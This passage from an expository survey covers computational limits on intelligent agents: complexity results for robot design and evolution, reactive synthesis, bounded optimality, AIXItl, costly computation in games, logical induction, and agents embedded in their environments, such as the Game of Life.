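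Wareham and colleagues then use parameterised complexity to find out where the difficulty comes from. Engineers had built successful robots of this type with at most ten layers, adding and testing them one at a time. It therefore seems plausible that adaptation is tractable if the robot is small, the trigger conditions are short and only a few things change. The paper proves that, on standard assumptions, these limits are not enough. However, choosing layers from a library is fixed-parameter tractable in either of two cases:

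- The finished robot and the library both have few layers.
- The robot can distinguish only a few kinds of square.

For newly designed layers, it is enough that the robot distinguishes few kinds of square and the trigger conditions are short.

Limited vision helps because it reduces the number of possible reflexes. A robot that distinguishes three kinds of square can have eight views, depending on which kinds are present. This allows 256 trigger conditions and, with four directions, 1,024 possible layers. With five kinds of square, there are about 17 billion possible layers, so the guarantee is useful in practice only for robots that distinguish very few kinds of square.

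Small robots may not need the guarantee, because a simulator could test every possible rewiring. A robot with ten layers has fewer than 120,000 rewirings with up to three link changes. The hardness result matters to an engineer who wants the same method to work for robots with hundreds of layers.

### Leaving the work to evolution

Wareham and colleagues say their result applies to evolution and learning as well as to engineers. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* develops this argument against three theories of how people make good decisions with limited brains. The theories are that people use a toolbox of simple rules, that their minds are made of many specialised modules, and that they balance the quality of a decision against the effort of thinking. All three depend on evolution having found the right rules or modules.

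The paper describes evolution's task as a computational problem. The input lists the situations an organism may meet, how it perceives them, and how good each action is in each situation. The task is to find a mind of the permitted kind whose average score reaches a given threshold, which can be below the best possible score, at no more than a given cost. This problem is NP-hard for all three theories.

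For example, suppose an animal can perceive 100 yes-or-no facts, but its rule may use only five of them. There are about 75 million ways to choose the five. If the rule may use 20, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose them, although the finished rule is still easy to use.

The paper also proves that a classically rational mind, which always picks the action with the highest expected value, is tractable to evolve. A single short program can go through every action and possible situation and pick the best action. It works in every environment, but it is intractable to run. The three theories instead make a mind easy to run by making it hard to evolve.

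*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* argues that mutation, reproduction and selection are a randomised search, and that such searches are subject to the same limits as other computations. These limits would therefore apply to evolution even if it is random and has no goal. The paper suggests that the world must be "friendly" in some way, so that the tasks organisms meet tend to be solvable, but it doesn't say what makes the world friendly.

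### Self-organisation

Some cognitive scientists reject the idea that the mind computes. On their view, behaviour emerges when brain and body rearrange themselves to satisfy the constraints of the task and the surroundings. Iris van Rooij replied in 2012 that for certain systems of constraints, no procedure, self-organised or not, reliably finds the right arrangement in a realistic amount of time.

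To see why, suppose each switch in the corridor has a small motor that flips it in response to the other switches, with no central control. If the motors could open the door within polynomially many flips whenever some combination of settings opens it, a computer could solve satisfiability in polynomial time by simulating them. This holds only if a computer can simulate the physical process without an exponential slowdown, which is plausible for motors and, as far as anyone knows, for brains.

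The word "reliably" is important. *Stochastic Computations in Cortical Microcircuit Models* describes simulated networks of noisy neurons that solve Sudoku puzzles without a programmed Sudoku algorithm. The connections only need to make combinations that break the rules less likely. Sudoku is NP-hard when the grid can be any size, but these networks are not guaranteed to solve every puzzle, so they are compatible with van Rooij's argument. They also show that self-organisation can work well on the instances people care about.

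### Programs that must be right forever

Reactive synthesis automatically builds a program that satisfies a specification for as long as the program runs. Engineers usually write the specification in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "at the next step" to ordinary logic.

Suppose two robots share a charging dock, and a controller must never admit both at once but must eventually admit each robot that asks. *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications* (Pnueli, 2006) analyses a problem of this kind and finds that no controller can solve it, because a robot that never leaves the dock keeps the other waiting forever. The engineer has to add the assumption that robots eventually leave.

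Researchers in the early 1980s accepted a specification if some sequence of events satisfied it, which is enough only if the environment cooperates. In 1988, Roni Rosner argued that the program should succeed against every possible environment, including a hostile one. This makes synthesis a game against the environment in which the program needs a winning strategy.

Pnueli and Rosner (1989), in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module*, showed that synthesis takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Pnueli traces the two exponentials to two steps of the method:

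1. The method translates the formula into an automaton that checks sequences of events. For a formula of length n, it may need about 2ⁿ states. This automaton may guess what will happen later, for example that a robot will never ask again.
2. A controller can't rely on guesses about the future, so the method builds a second automaton that keeps track of all the guesses that could still be right. If the first automaton has m states, the second may need 2ᵐ or more.

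Ignoring constant factors, a formula of length 5 leads to 2³² states, or about four billion, and one of length 10 leads to 2¹⁰²⁴. No method can avoid doubly exponential growth in the worst case, whether or not P = NP.

Pnueli recalls that the result discouraged research on synthesis for a long time. Researchers made progress partly by restricting the specifications. If the rule has the form "p is always true", a program can start with all states where p is true and repeatedly remove those from which the environment can force a violation. The controller then only has to stay within the remaining states. The two robots' requests and the controller's two permissions can combine in 16 ways, 12 of which obey the rule against admitting both robots. The controller can always refuse a robot, so all 12 remain. This method takes time proportional to the size of the game, but with 40 robots the game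 has 2⁸⁰ combinations.

Engineers have used efficient methods for restricted specifications to build hardware protocols and robot controllers (*A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis*, 2016). Other tools, such as Spot's *ltlsynt*, handle the full logic. According to the *ltlsynt* documentation, if any controller can satisfy a specification, one with finite memory can.

Another approach measures the work against the size of the finished program. *Reactive Synthesis*, a set of lecture notes, explains that the classic method is the best possible relative to the length of the formula, but may produce a larger program than necessary. Bounded synthesis instead looks for a controller with as few states as possible, which helps engineers because a controller can be too large to build.

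### Who faces the worst case

In all these theorems, the input is a description of an environment and a task, and the method must work for every input. This requirement is appropriate for a company that promises to quickly design a working robot for any warehouse its customers describe, or for a synthesis tool that accepts every formula.

As in the dispute over AI-by-Learning, hardness for a whole class of inputs doesn't make any single input intractable, so the theorems don't show that a design is hard to find for an engineer with one warehouse. The engineer can also change the problem by requiring robots to leave the dock or by putting barcodes on the floor.

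The theorems assume a complete description of the environment, which makes the design problem easier than evolution's. Evolution never has such a description. It works by trying out organisms, and each trial reveals only one way that events might go. The theorems also set a stricter standard, because they require success whenever success is possible. Evolution often fails, and species die out.

The theorems count against the claim that evolution can be relied on to fit an organism's rules to any environment, but they don't rule out that evolution produced the simple rules people use. Anyone who uses evolution to explain good decisions therefore still has to explain what made the actual environment easy to adapt to.

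A robot that rewires itself whenever its surroundings change is closer to the worst case, especially if the changes are unpredictable and it has little time to adapt. But it usually starts from a design that nearly works, and acquisition depth takes that starting point into account, while these theorems do not.

Like the table of distances, a design reduces total computation only after enough uses, but many robots can share it. Suppose a search for better wiring takes 10¹² operations, and the new wiring saves 100,000 operations per delivery round. The savings match the operations spent on the search after ten million rounds. A single robot that makes ten rounds a day would need about 2,700 years to reach that point, but 10,000 robots with the same wiring would need only 100 days. If the search took 2¹⁰⁰ operations, the same fleet would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ years.

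## The best program for a limited machine

The design theorems in the previous section assume an environment that doesn't change until the robot acts, so the robot can think for as long as it likes before each action. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) calls such environments synchronous. Writing code is usually synchronous, but crossing a road isn't. A robot that takes ten seconds to work out that it has a four-second gap in the traffic will miss the gap.

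One response is to judge a whole program by how well it performs over time on particular hardware. A slow program then scores lower because of what happens while it computes, so nobody has to set a separate limit on the number of steps.

### Time and energy as costs

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) tests language models in three games that keep running while the player thinks: Freeway, Snake and Overcooked. One kind of agent reasons briefly to respond quickly, and another reasons at length. As the games get harder and faster, an agent that combines both approaches consistently does better than either alone.

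Thórisson (2013), in *Reductio ad Absurdum*, complains that Turing's model of computation leaves out time and energy, although their scarcity is a main reason intelligence exists. With unlimited time, an agent could solve any problem by searching all the possibilities, so it wouldn't need intelligence.

Part of this complaint is too strong. T(n) counts steps, and an engineer who knows the processor's speed can convert steps into seconds. But the standard model doesn't include a world that keeps changing during those seconds. Even unlimited computation wouldn't be enough for every task. Hutter points out that it would make perfect chess and NP-complete problems trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, which are hard even to define precisely. An agent facing the two doors from an earlier section could also think forever without finding out which one is good.

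Thinking also uses energy. Suppose a robot's processor uses 50 watts and driving takes 100 joules per metre. A minute of planning uses 3,000 joules, so it saves energy only if it shortens the route by more than 30 metres. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) proposes putting budgets for observation, action, computation and memory into a single objective. Researchers could then measure how much energy and delay a small improvement in prediction or control is worth.

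### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, compare four standards of rationality:

- A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed.
- A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the action that was best when it started thinking. A chess program of this kind chooses the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.
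- A metalevel rational agent performs the best combination of computations and action for each decision. But choosing the computations also takes computation, and this choice is often harder than the original decision.
- A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that does best on its hardware.

To define the last standard, they describe a machine M as a fixed interpreter that runs a program l one time step at a time:

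(new internal state, action) = M(l, internal state, observation).

Only a finite number of instructions fit into one step. If the program hasn't finished thinking by then, its action may be to do nothing. Let **E** be a class of possible environments with known probabilities, and let V(l, M, **E**) be the expected utility of everything that happens when l runs on M. The bounded-optimal program is

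l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**),

which means the program with the highest value of V among all those that M can run.

This definition sets no separate limit on running time. It also covers persistence, because the internal state can hold the results of earlier work. A best program exists because the machine can hold only finitely many programs. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory has 2²⁶ bits, so it can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected score in tournament chess. Russell and Subramanian, who give this example, do not identify that program.

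A perfectly rational chess player would have to make the best possible move before its clock ran out, and they argue that no program on an ordinary computer can do this. They call a behaviour feasible on a machine if some program produces each action on time. This is a much stronger requirement than computability, which only requires that some program produce each action eventually.

### A mail sorter with deadlines

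Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads the zip code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The next letter arrives at an unpredictable moment, when the machine must sort the current letter using its best reading so far. If it has no reading, it puts the letter in a reject bin.

Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. A fast neural network takes 2 seconds and reads 40% of zip codes correctly, while a slow one takes 5 seconds and reads 70% correctly. If the machine runs the fast network and then the slow one, they finish after 2 and 7 seconds. The expected share of correctly sorted letters is:

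| Program | Correctly sorted |
|---|---|
| Fast network only | 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% |
| Slow network only | 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% |
| Fast, then slow | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 41% |

The third program is best because it usually has some answer ready and sometimes has a good one. If the next letter's arrival time were known in advance, the machine would need only one network, the most accurate one that finishes in time. It would also need only one if there were no deadline but each second of running time reduced the score by a fixed amount c. The best network would then be the one with the highest accuracy minus c times its running time.

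When deadlines are unpredictable, the designer has to choose a sequence of networks. Russell and Subramanian prove that at least one of the best sequences runs its networks in order of increasing accuracy. With 40 networks, 2⁴⁰ sequences (about 1.1 trillion) follow that order. A method that stores the best results for shorter sequences takes only on the order of n²L operations, where n is the number of networks and L is their total running time. If the networks take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 seconds, L is 820 and n²L is about 1.3 million.

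They simulated a sorter with these 40 networks, assuming that a network with running time t has accuracy 1 − e^(−0.9t). The sorter did best at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the best sequence scored about 7% more per second than the best single network on the same hardware. In another simulation, the advantage of using a sequence grew as arrival times became less regular.

The letter-sorting example shows that a designer can sometimes find a bounded-optimal program and that such a program can be worth having. The sorter resets its internal state after every letter, so the example doesn't show the value of memory.

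### Optimal up to a constant speed-up

Strict bounded optimality is fragile because wasting one instruction may stop a program from being the best, and a slightly different processor may have a different best program. Complexity theorists ignore constant factors for similar reasons.

Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker property. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l achieves on machine M in any environment of complexity n. The program is asymptotically bounded optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n > n₀,

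V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n),

where kM is the same machine made k times as fast. In other words, the program needs only a faster machine to match any rival in the worst case.

Giving the program k times as long instead wouldn't work. The next letter arrives whether or not the program has finished, and a program that controls when it stops computing might not use the extra time well.

The standard theory is a special case of this one. Suppose that only a correct answer has value and that it is worth less the longer it takes. A program is then asymptotically bounded optimal exactly when no other program's worst-case running time is better by more than a constant factor. But Russell and Subramanian simply assume a suitable measure, n, of an environment's complexity, so the earlier questions about how to choose the input size apply here too.

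The weaker property also allows a single program to handle every pattern of deadlines. If the deadline is known to be 1 second, the best program for the two-network sorter runs nothing. For 2 or 4 seconds it runs the fast network, and for 8 seconds it runs the slow one. A universal program runs the fast network and then the slow one. On a machine four times as fast, it has the fast network's answer after 0.5 seconds and the slow network's after 2.25. On the original machine, the best program for a known deadline needs 2 seconds to get the fast network's answer or 7 to get the slow network's, so the universal program's answer is at least as good whenever the next letter arrives.

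The factor of four comes from doubling the deadlines. Suppose a rival acts at time t. The first deadline at or after t is less than 2t, and all the deadlines up to and including that one add up to less than 4t.

A designer might well buy a machine four times as fast, but the definition allows any constant k. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with such a program "unless k were enormous".

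### AIXItl and its exponential overhead

Hutter's AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, has an enormous constant. AIXI, the ideal agent from the first section, gives an environment program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ).

AIXI's guarantees are about how many observations it needs, not how much it computes. Hutter gives the example of a message encrypted with a public key that is the product of two large primes. AIXI would need very little information to learn how to decrypt it, because "find the prime factors" is a short instruction, but following it may take too long to be practical.

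AIXItl limits the programs it considers to l bits and t steps per cycle, where a cycle is one observation and one action. It works as follows:

1. It goes through every string of P bits and keeps those that are valid proofs that some program never overestimates its future reward.
2. It discards any of these programs that are longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle it runs every remaining program for at most t steps. Each one recommends an action and estimates the reward that would follow.
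4. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

The programs keep their memory from one cycle to the next, so they can reuse earlier work. Hutter proves that AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits l and t that has a proof of at most P bits.

The preparation takes on the order of P² × 2ᴾ steps, and each cycle takes on the order of 2ˡ × t. With l = 100 and t = 1,000,000, a computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about 40 billion years to choose one action. A hundred bits is about 12 characters of text, too short for most useful programs. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes a predictor that competes with every short, fast program, and its overhead also grows exponentially with the length of the program.

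AIXItl therefore doesn't obey the limits it sets for its rivals. A bounded-optimal program has to beat them on the same machine.

The proof requirement also excludes some programs that act well, because nobody can give a short proof that their estimates are never too high. Another difficulty is that a different program may take over in each cycle. Hutter compares this to continuing a chess game that someone else started, which is usually very hard even for a good player.

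### Paying for computation

Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, penalize computation instead of limiting it. Each player in a game chooses a Turing machine, and the player's utility depends on both the machine's actions and the resources it uses on its input.

In one example, a player gets a random odd number and has to say whether it is prime. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and passing earns $1. In standard game theory, where computation is free, the player should always work out the answer. But this earns only $1 more than passing, so if the computation costs more than $1, the player should pass. Always guessing "not prime" would lose about $27 on average, because about 3% of odd numbers of around 100 bits are prime.

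Testing whether a number is prime is tractable because it takes polynomial time, but the best decision here is still to leave the problem unsolved. That decision depends on how much the agent loses by taking each step, which complexity classes don't measure.

Penalising players for computation can also remove a game's equilibrium, a choice of machines from which no player gains by switching. In rock-paper-scissors, the usual equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. Suppose randomising carries a slightly larger penalty than always making the same move. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move scores at least as well as a random one and has a smaller penalty, so neither player randomises. But if both make fixed moves, at least one could do better with a different move, so no pair of machines is an equilibrium. Halpern and Pass show that an equilibrium exists under fairly natural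 conditions if randomising adds no penalty.

In other games, a penalty for using memory can support cooperation. Halpern and Pass consider a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, in which later points count for less. Defecting in the last round against tit for tat gains 2 points, but the player has to keep track of the round number. If each round's points count for 90% of the previous round's, the gain after 100 rounds is worth only about 0.00005 points. Subtracting even a tiny amount for memory use then makes tit for tat an equilibrium.

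In Rubinstein's model, a preference for fewer states has the opposite effect. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (2026) similarly proves that if each state costs more than the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, both players always defect in the only equilibrium. The results differ partly because the models count memory differently. Halpern and Pass's machines receive the opponent's last move as input, so they can play tit for tat without memory, whereas Rubinstein's automata need a second state for it.

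A theorist who can choose the costs freely could explain almost any behaviour. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that any computable strategy becomes the best one if every alternative has a high enough cost. The theory is therefore informative only if there is separate evidence about the costs. To get such evidence, they suggest giving people a counter that shows how many rounds remain. If people then behave differently, remembering the round number probably had a cost.

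### Betting on digits nobody has computed

An agent also has to decide what to believe about calculations it hasn't finished. Suppose it can take a guaranteed 0.6 points or a bet that pays 1 point if the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of π is 1 and nothing otherwise. Standard decision theory assumes the agent knows all logical and mathematical truths, so the only way to follow it is to compute the digit. That is probably infeasible, and the sensible choice is the 0.6 points.

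Logical induction, a theory by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives such an agent something like probabilities. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes how it assigns each mathematical statement a price between 0 and 1, as if the statement were a share, and updates the prices as a slow process proves more theorems. The one condition is that no polynomial-time trader who risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profit. If statements of the form "this digit is 1" kept selling for 0.6 when only half the digits were 1, a trader could profit by repeatedly selling them.

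The condition doesn't determine how soon the prices become good. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory gives no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, build partly on this work, but their agent makes choices. In each round it picks an option and estimates its reward. It also considers a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

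- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that in each round the agent can either bet on a new digit of π or take a guaranteed reward of 0.6. The hypothesis "take the 0.6" always yields the reward it predicts, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent's estimates are at least 0.6, and by the first condition its average reward must be at least 0.6. If the agent can't predict the digits, betting on them earns only 0.5 on average, so it must take the 0.6 in almost every round.

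The conditions also work when the rewards depend on the agent's own choice. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all logical truths would know which option it would take and would then prefer the other, which is a contradiction. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent learns from the rewards it receives. The second option gives nothing whenever the agent takes it, so the agent learns to take the first.

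One way to construct such an agent is to hold an auction in every round. Hypotheses bid for control, and the highest bidder chooses the option, pays what it promised, and collects the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but each one also receives a small allowance, so it can eventually bid again.

If each hypothesis takes at most on the order of g(t) steps in round t, the agent takes on the order of g(t) × q(t) steps, where q may grow as slowly as the designer likes. The extra factor is unavoidable because, without it, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different one and promise a higher reward, and the agent could never test that hypothesis.

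This overhead is far smaller than AIXItl's because the guarantee applies only in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which hypothesis number i receives 1/(i²t) in round t. Unless it earns money another way, the tenth hypothesis must wait about 3 × 10²¹ rounds before it can bid 0.5. With an allowance of 1/(i²√t), which the theory also permits, it waits only about 660 rounds. Both agents meet the conditions, so a designer can't choose between them from the conditions alone.

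The theory is also myopic, because the value of each choice depends only on the reward in the current round. A robot could meet both conditions even if it ruined its battery for a little more reward today.

The models limit different things and offer different guarantees:

| Model | What it limits | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded optimality | The agent's machine | The highest expected utility of any program on that machine |
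| AIXItl | The length and speed of rival programs | An estimate at least as high as that of any rival with a short enough proof |
| Costly computation | Nothing, but resources have a price | No player gains by switching machines, if an equilibrium exists |
| Bounded inductive rationality | The time each hypothesis takes | In the limit, an average reward at least as high as any that a fast hypothesis can guarantee |

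### Finding the program

Defining the best program is of little use to an engineer who can't find it. There are 2^(2²⁶) chess programs, far too many to try, and the previous section's results suggest that no clever method works for every environment. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for classes of programs larger than their sequences of networks. Oesterheld and colleagues observe that bounded optimality moves the decision from the agent to its designer, who may face the same difficulties. Halpern and Pass avoid the problem by assuming that players already know which machine is best, perhaps from long experience.

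But an engineer can use the measure without finding the best program, by running two programs on the same machine in the same environments and comparing their scores. A near-optimal program may also be good enough. Suppose a learning method produces networks for the mail sorter whose accuracy is within 0.01 of the best possible for their running times, and estimates that accuracy to within 0.01. Russell and Subramanian's analysis then implies that a sequence built from these networks loses at most 0.03 in expected accuracy.

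An agent that keeps learning complicates this further, because searching for a better program is part of its work. In Sunehag's framework, an agent's work includes choosing which computations to perform and updating its beliefs. Russell and Subramanian note that a learning agent may have no stable best program if its memory is too small, and may have to keep rewriting itself as its program becomes obsolete.

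### Choosing the environments

The best program also depends on the class of environments. If letters arrive exactly every five seconds, running only the slow network sorts 70% of them correctly. Running the fast network first, which was best when arrivals were unpredictable, sorts 40% correctly, because the slow network never finishes.

AIXI considers every computable environment, but its designer must still choose how to weight them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that some weights prevent AIXI from ever learning to act optimally. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves that no agent can meet a strong version of the requirement to become optimal in every computable environment. An agent can meet a weaker version in some cases, depending on how much it values future rewards, but the agent the paper constructs is uncomputable.

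A designer therefore has to make some assumption about the world. Bounded optimality at least makes the assumption explicit.

### A program outside its world

In Russell and Subramanian's definition, the environment's next state depends only on its current state and the agent's action. The environment can send the program observations, but it can't change the program or slow down the machine. The definition therefore leaves out failures such as a robot's battery running flat. Hutter notes that a robot may work perfectly until its battery is almost empty and then stop for good, before it has had time to learn to recharge. Such a robot needs some built-in ability to maintain itself, much as animals have reflexes.

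*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveys versions of AIXI that treat the agent as part of its environment. It favours reflective AIXI, which is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, but notes that this is still a model of an agent with unlimited computation. Bounded optimality limits the agent's computation but does not treat the agent as part of the environment. A definition that does both needs an environment that also runs the agent's program.

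## Agents computed by their own environment

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, define intelligence for agents that are computed by their environment. In their model, the environment runs the agent's program and can also rewrite or erase it. They model agents this way because an agent that doesn't recognise that its memory could be altered from outside may take large risks. For example, a robot might leave its memory card where anyone can swap it.

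### Moving the agent into the world

Orseau and Ring start from two earlier measures. Shane Legg's measure of universal intelligence scores a policy π by its reward in all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν).

The sum runs over environments ν, K(ν) is the algorithmic complexity of ν, and V(π, ν) is the expected total reward, which is at most 1. AIXI has the highest possible score. But Legg's measure ignores computing time, and Orseau and Ring point out that a machine built to this standard would compute forever without acting. Their other starting point is bounded optimality, which scores a program on a particular machine.

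They combine the two and then move the agent into the world in three steps:

1. The agent is a program with a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of computing steps per interaction. Each time, it outputs an action and the program it will run next, so it can improve itself.
2. The program and its memory become part of the environment. The agent now only proposes its next program, and the environment determines what that program actually is. An outside computer with unlimited power still runs it.
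3. The outside computer disappears. The environment runs the program, so it also determines how much computing the agent gets.

From step 2 on, the model no longer needs separate channels for actions and observations. The environment can write a camera image straight into the agent's memory and read the agent's action from that memory.

| Model | What runs the agent | What limits it | Can the world rewrite it? |
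|---|---|---|---|
| Legg's measure | An outside computer | Nothing | No |
| Bounded optimality | A fixed machine outside the world | The machine's speed and memory | No |
| Agent after step 2 | An outside computer | Nothing | Yes |
| Agent after step 3 | The world | The world, plus a maximum length for the first program | Yes |

### The value of a first program

Let π₁ be the agent's first program and πₜ whatever the agent's part of the world contains at time t. The probability that the world produces πₜ, given everything before it, is ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁). A utility function u gives each history a number between 0 and 1, and the weights γₜ, which add up to 1, determine how much each moment counts. The value of a history is then

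V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)],

where the sum runs over everything the agent could become at time t. In words, the value is the average, over all possible next states of the agent, of the utility at that moment plus the value of what follows. The best agent is the first program with the highest value:

π* = argmax V(π₁), over all programs π₁ of at most l bits.

Without the length limit l, the best first program might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret l as the number of bits programmers are willing to write. The limit applies only at the start, so the program may grow later if the world has room for it.

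Suppose a delivery program earns a utility of 1 at each step, but each step carries a 10% risk that a faulty message permanently overwrites it. A more careful program spends half its time checking messages, so it earns only 0.5 per step, but its risk is 1%. If the weight of step t is 0.01 × 0.99^(t−1), the first program has a value of about 0.08 and the careful one about 0.25. A measure that treats the programs as running safely outside the world would assign them values of 1 and 0.5, reversing their ranking.

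The equation includes bounded optimality as a special case. If ρ describes a world with a computer that nothing else can interfere with, the best initial program is the bounded-optimal one for that computer. If ρ is a mixture of all computable worlds, the equation averages over them, as Legg's measure does. AIXI ranks highest on Legg's measure, but it can't under this equation because no computable world could run it.

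Orseau and Ring also describe an agent in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change by the same rule. The initial program sets the states of a square of cells, and the utility is 1 as long as the square contains a certain pattern, called the agent's "heart". Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so the best program may have to detect and avoid them. The program doesn't need to refer to the heart, because the utility function is only used to score the program.

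An agent that works out the consequences of its own actions has to reason about a world that contains this reasoning. The equation scores every possible first program without specifying how the agent should do this, and the highest-scoring program handles the problem as well as is worthwhile in its world. Orseau and Ring add that only the processes that write the first program, such as programmers, make a genuine choice, and that the agent's later decisions are just computations carried out by the world.

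### An equation with an unknown in it

The difficulty is ρ, which stands for the laws and contents of the universe. Orseau and Ring write that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that their framework provides no way to estimate ρ, because it assumes nothing about what the agent observes. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* says the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but questions whether a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Orseau and Ring concede that, for narrow tasks, their framework may be a step backward from bounded optimality. For example, to compare two programs for a mail sorter, an engineer would have to describe the sorting office, its power supply and the people who could unplug the machine.

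Smaller changes to AIXI keep more of the original theory. Some change is necessary because AIXI's guarantees assume a world that is easier to compute than AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that a world containing a second AIXI breaks this assumption, so the guarantees no longer apply.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* analyses an agent called joint AIXI, which predicts its own actions along with its observations, as if one program had produced both. In the simplest test world, each observation repeats the agent's last action. The paper proves that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never becomes reliably certain of this rule. These sequences are uncomputable, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever produce one. A small correction to make the predictor's probabilities add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment, whatever the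 actions.

### The big world hypothesis

All these agents come from theories in which learning eventually ends, or could end, with the right answer. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton reject this as unrealistic in their big world hypothesis (2024). According to Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), a summary of an earlier talk, the hypothesis is that in many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best policy even with infinite data. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that such a world looks to the agent as if it is always changing.

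A world can look this way even if its rules never change. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) considers a program that predicts electricity prices, which follow different patterns in summer and winter. A large network can learn both patterns and then stop learning. A small network has room for only one, so it does best to relearn each pattern when its season arrives. People do the same when they relearn every year how to fill in a tax form.

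Kumar and colleagues therefore judge an agent by its long-run average reward under a limit on computation per step. Forgetting information doesn't lower this average if the information never matters again, and lowers it only a little if the agent can relearn it quickly.

Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, limit memory instead. The information that an agent's internal state contains about its history may not exceed the agent's capacity, c. They set two conditions for a "big world". The best agent with capacity c must never stop learning, and its prediction error must shrink only in proportion to 1/cᵏ for some fixed k. With k = 1, cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times the capacity, however large the agent already is.

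Many problems don't meet the second condition. Wen, Precup and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning*, solve the case of an agent that tracks a drifting quantity, such as a temperature, from noisy readings. If the agent retains B bits of information and λ is the variance of the best estimate it could make with unlimited memory, the limit on memory adds an error of

λ × 4^(−B).

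Five bits reduce this to about a thousandth of λ, and more memory hardly helps. In a big world with k = 1, doubling the capacity from five bits to ten would only halve the error.

Kumar and colleagues use Rule 110 as a test world. It is a row of cells with a simple update rule that can carry out any computation. A network sees 16 of 32 cells and predicts their contents up to 16 steps later. Doubling the network's size roughly halved its error on the longer-range predictions. But a row of 32 cells has only about four billion states, so this is evidence about a range of network sizes, not agents of every size.

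Whether the real world is big in this sense is an open question. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models converge on the same representation of reality. If that is right, an agent trained in a rich enough simulator should do well in the real world without further learning. But more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, so it has more to model. Sutton and Javed, who have since founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, argue in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that the world is far more complex than any simulator.

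### An agent in the Game of Life

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues object that limits like c are ad hoc and hard to measure outside simple cases. They prefer a limit that follows from the agent being part of its world.

Their example of a world is John Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on an endless grid. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and an empty cell comes alive if exactly three are. Life has the two properties that Lewandowski and colleagues require of what they call a universal-local environment:

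- **Universal:** with the right starting pattern, it can carry out any computation, including that of any agent program.
- **Local:** every cell follows the same rule, and its next value depends only on a fixed, finite neighbourhood.

An agent is a finite set of cells that hold its internal state θ, together with input cells x and output cells y. It works in a loop:

y = π(x; θ) and new θ = u(x; θ).

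The functions π and u are nothing extra. They describe what the rules of Life do to these cells.

Suppose the internal state occupies a square of 10 × 10 cells. Its contents after one step depend on the square and the 44 cells surrounding it. After 100 steps, they depend on 44,000 cells outside the square, because influences can travel one cell per step. The agent can't store the contents of all these cells, and it sees only its input cells. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the outside world affects the internal state only through the input cells, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process with infinitely many states. This holds for every agent in such a world, however large, so nobody has to impose a limit on the agent.

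Because the agent is built from cells, it also can't read or write anything smaller than its own parts, and one of its steps may take several of the world's steps.

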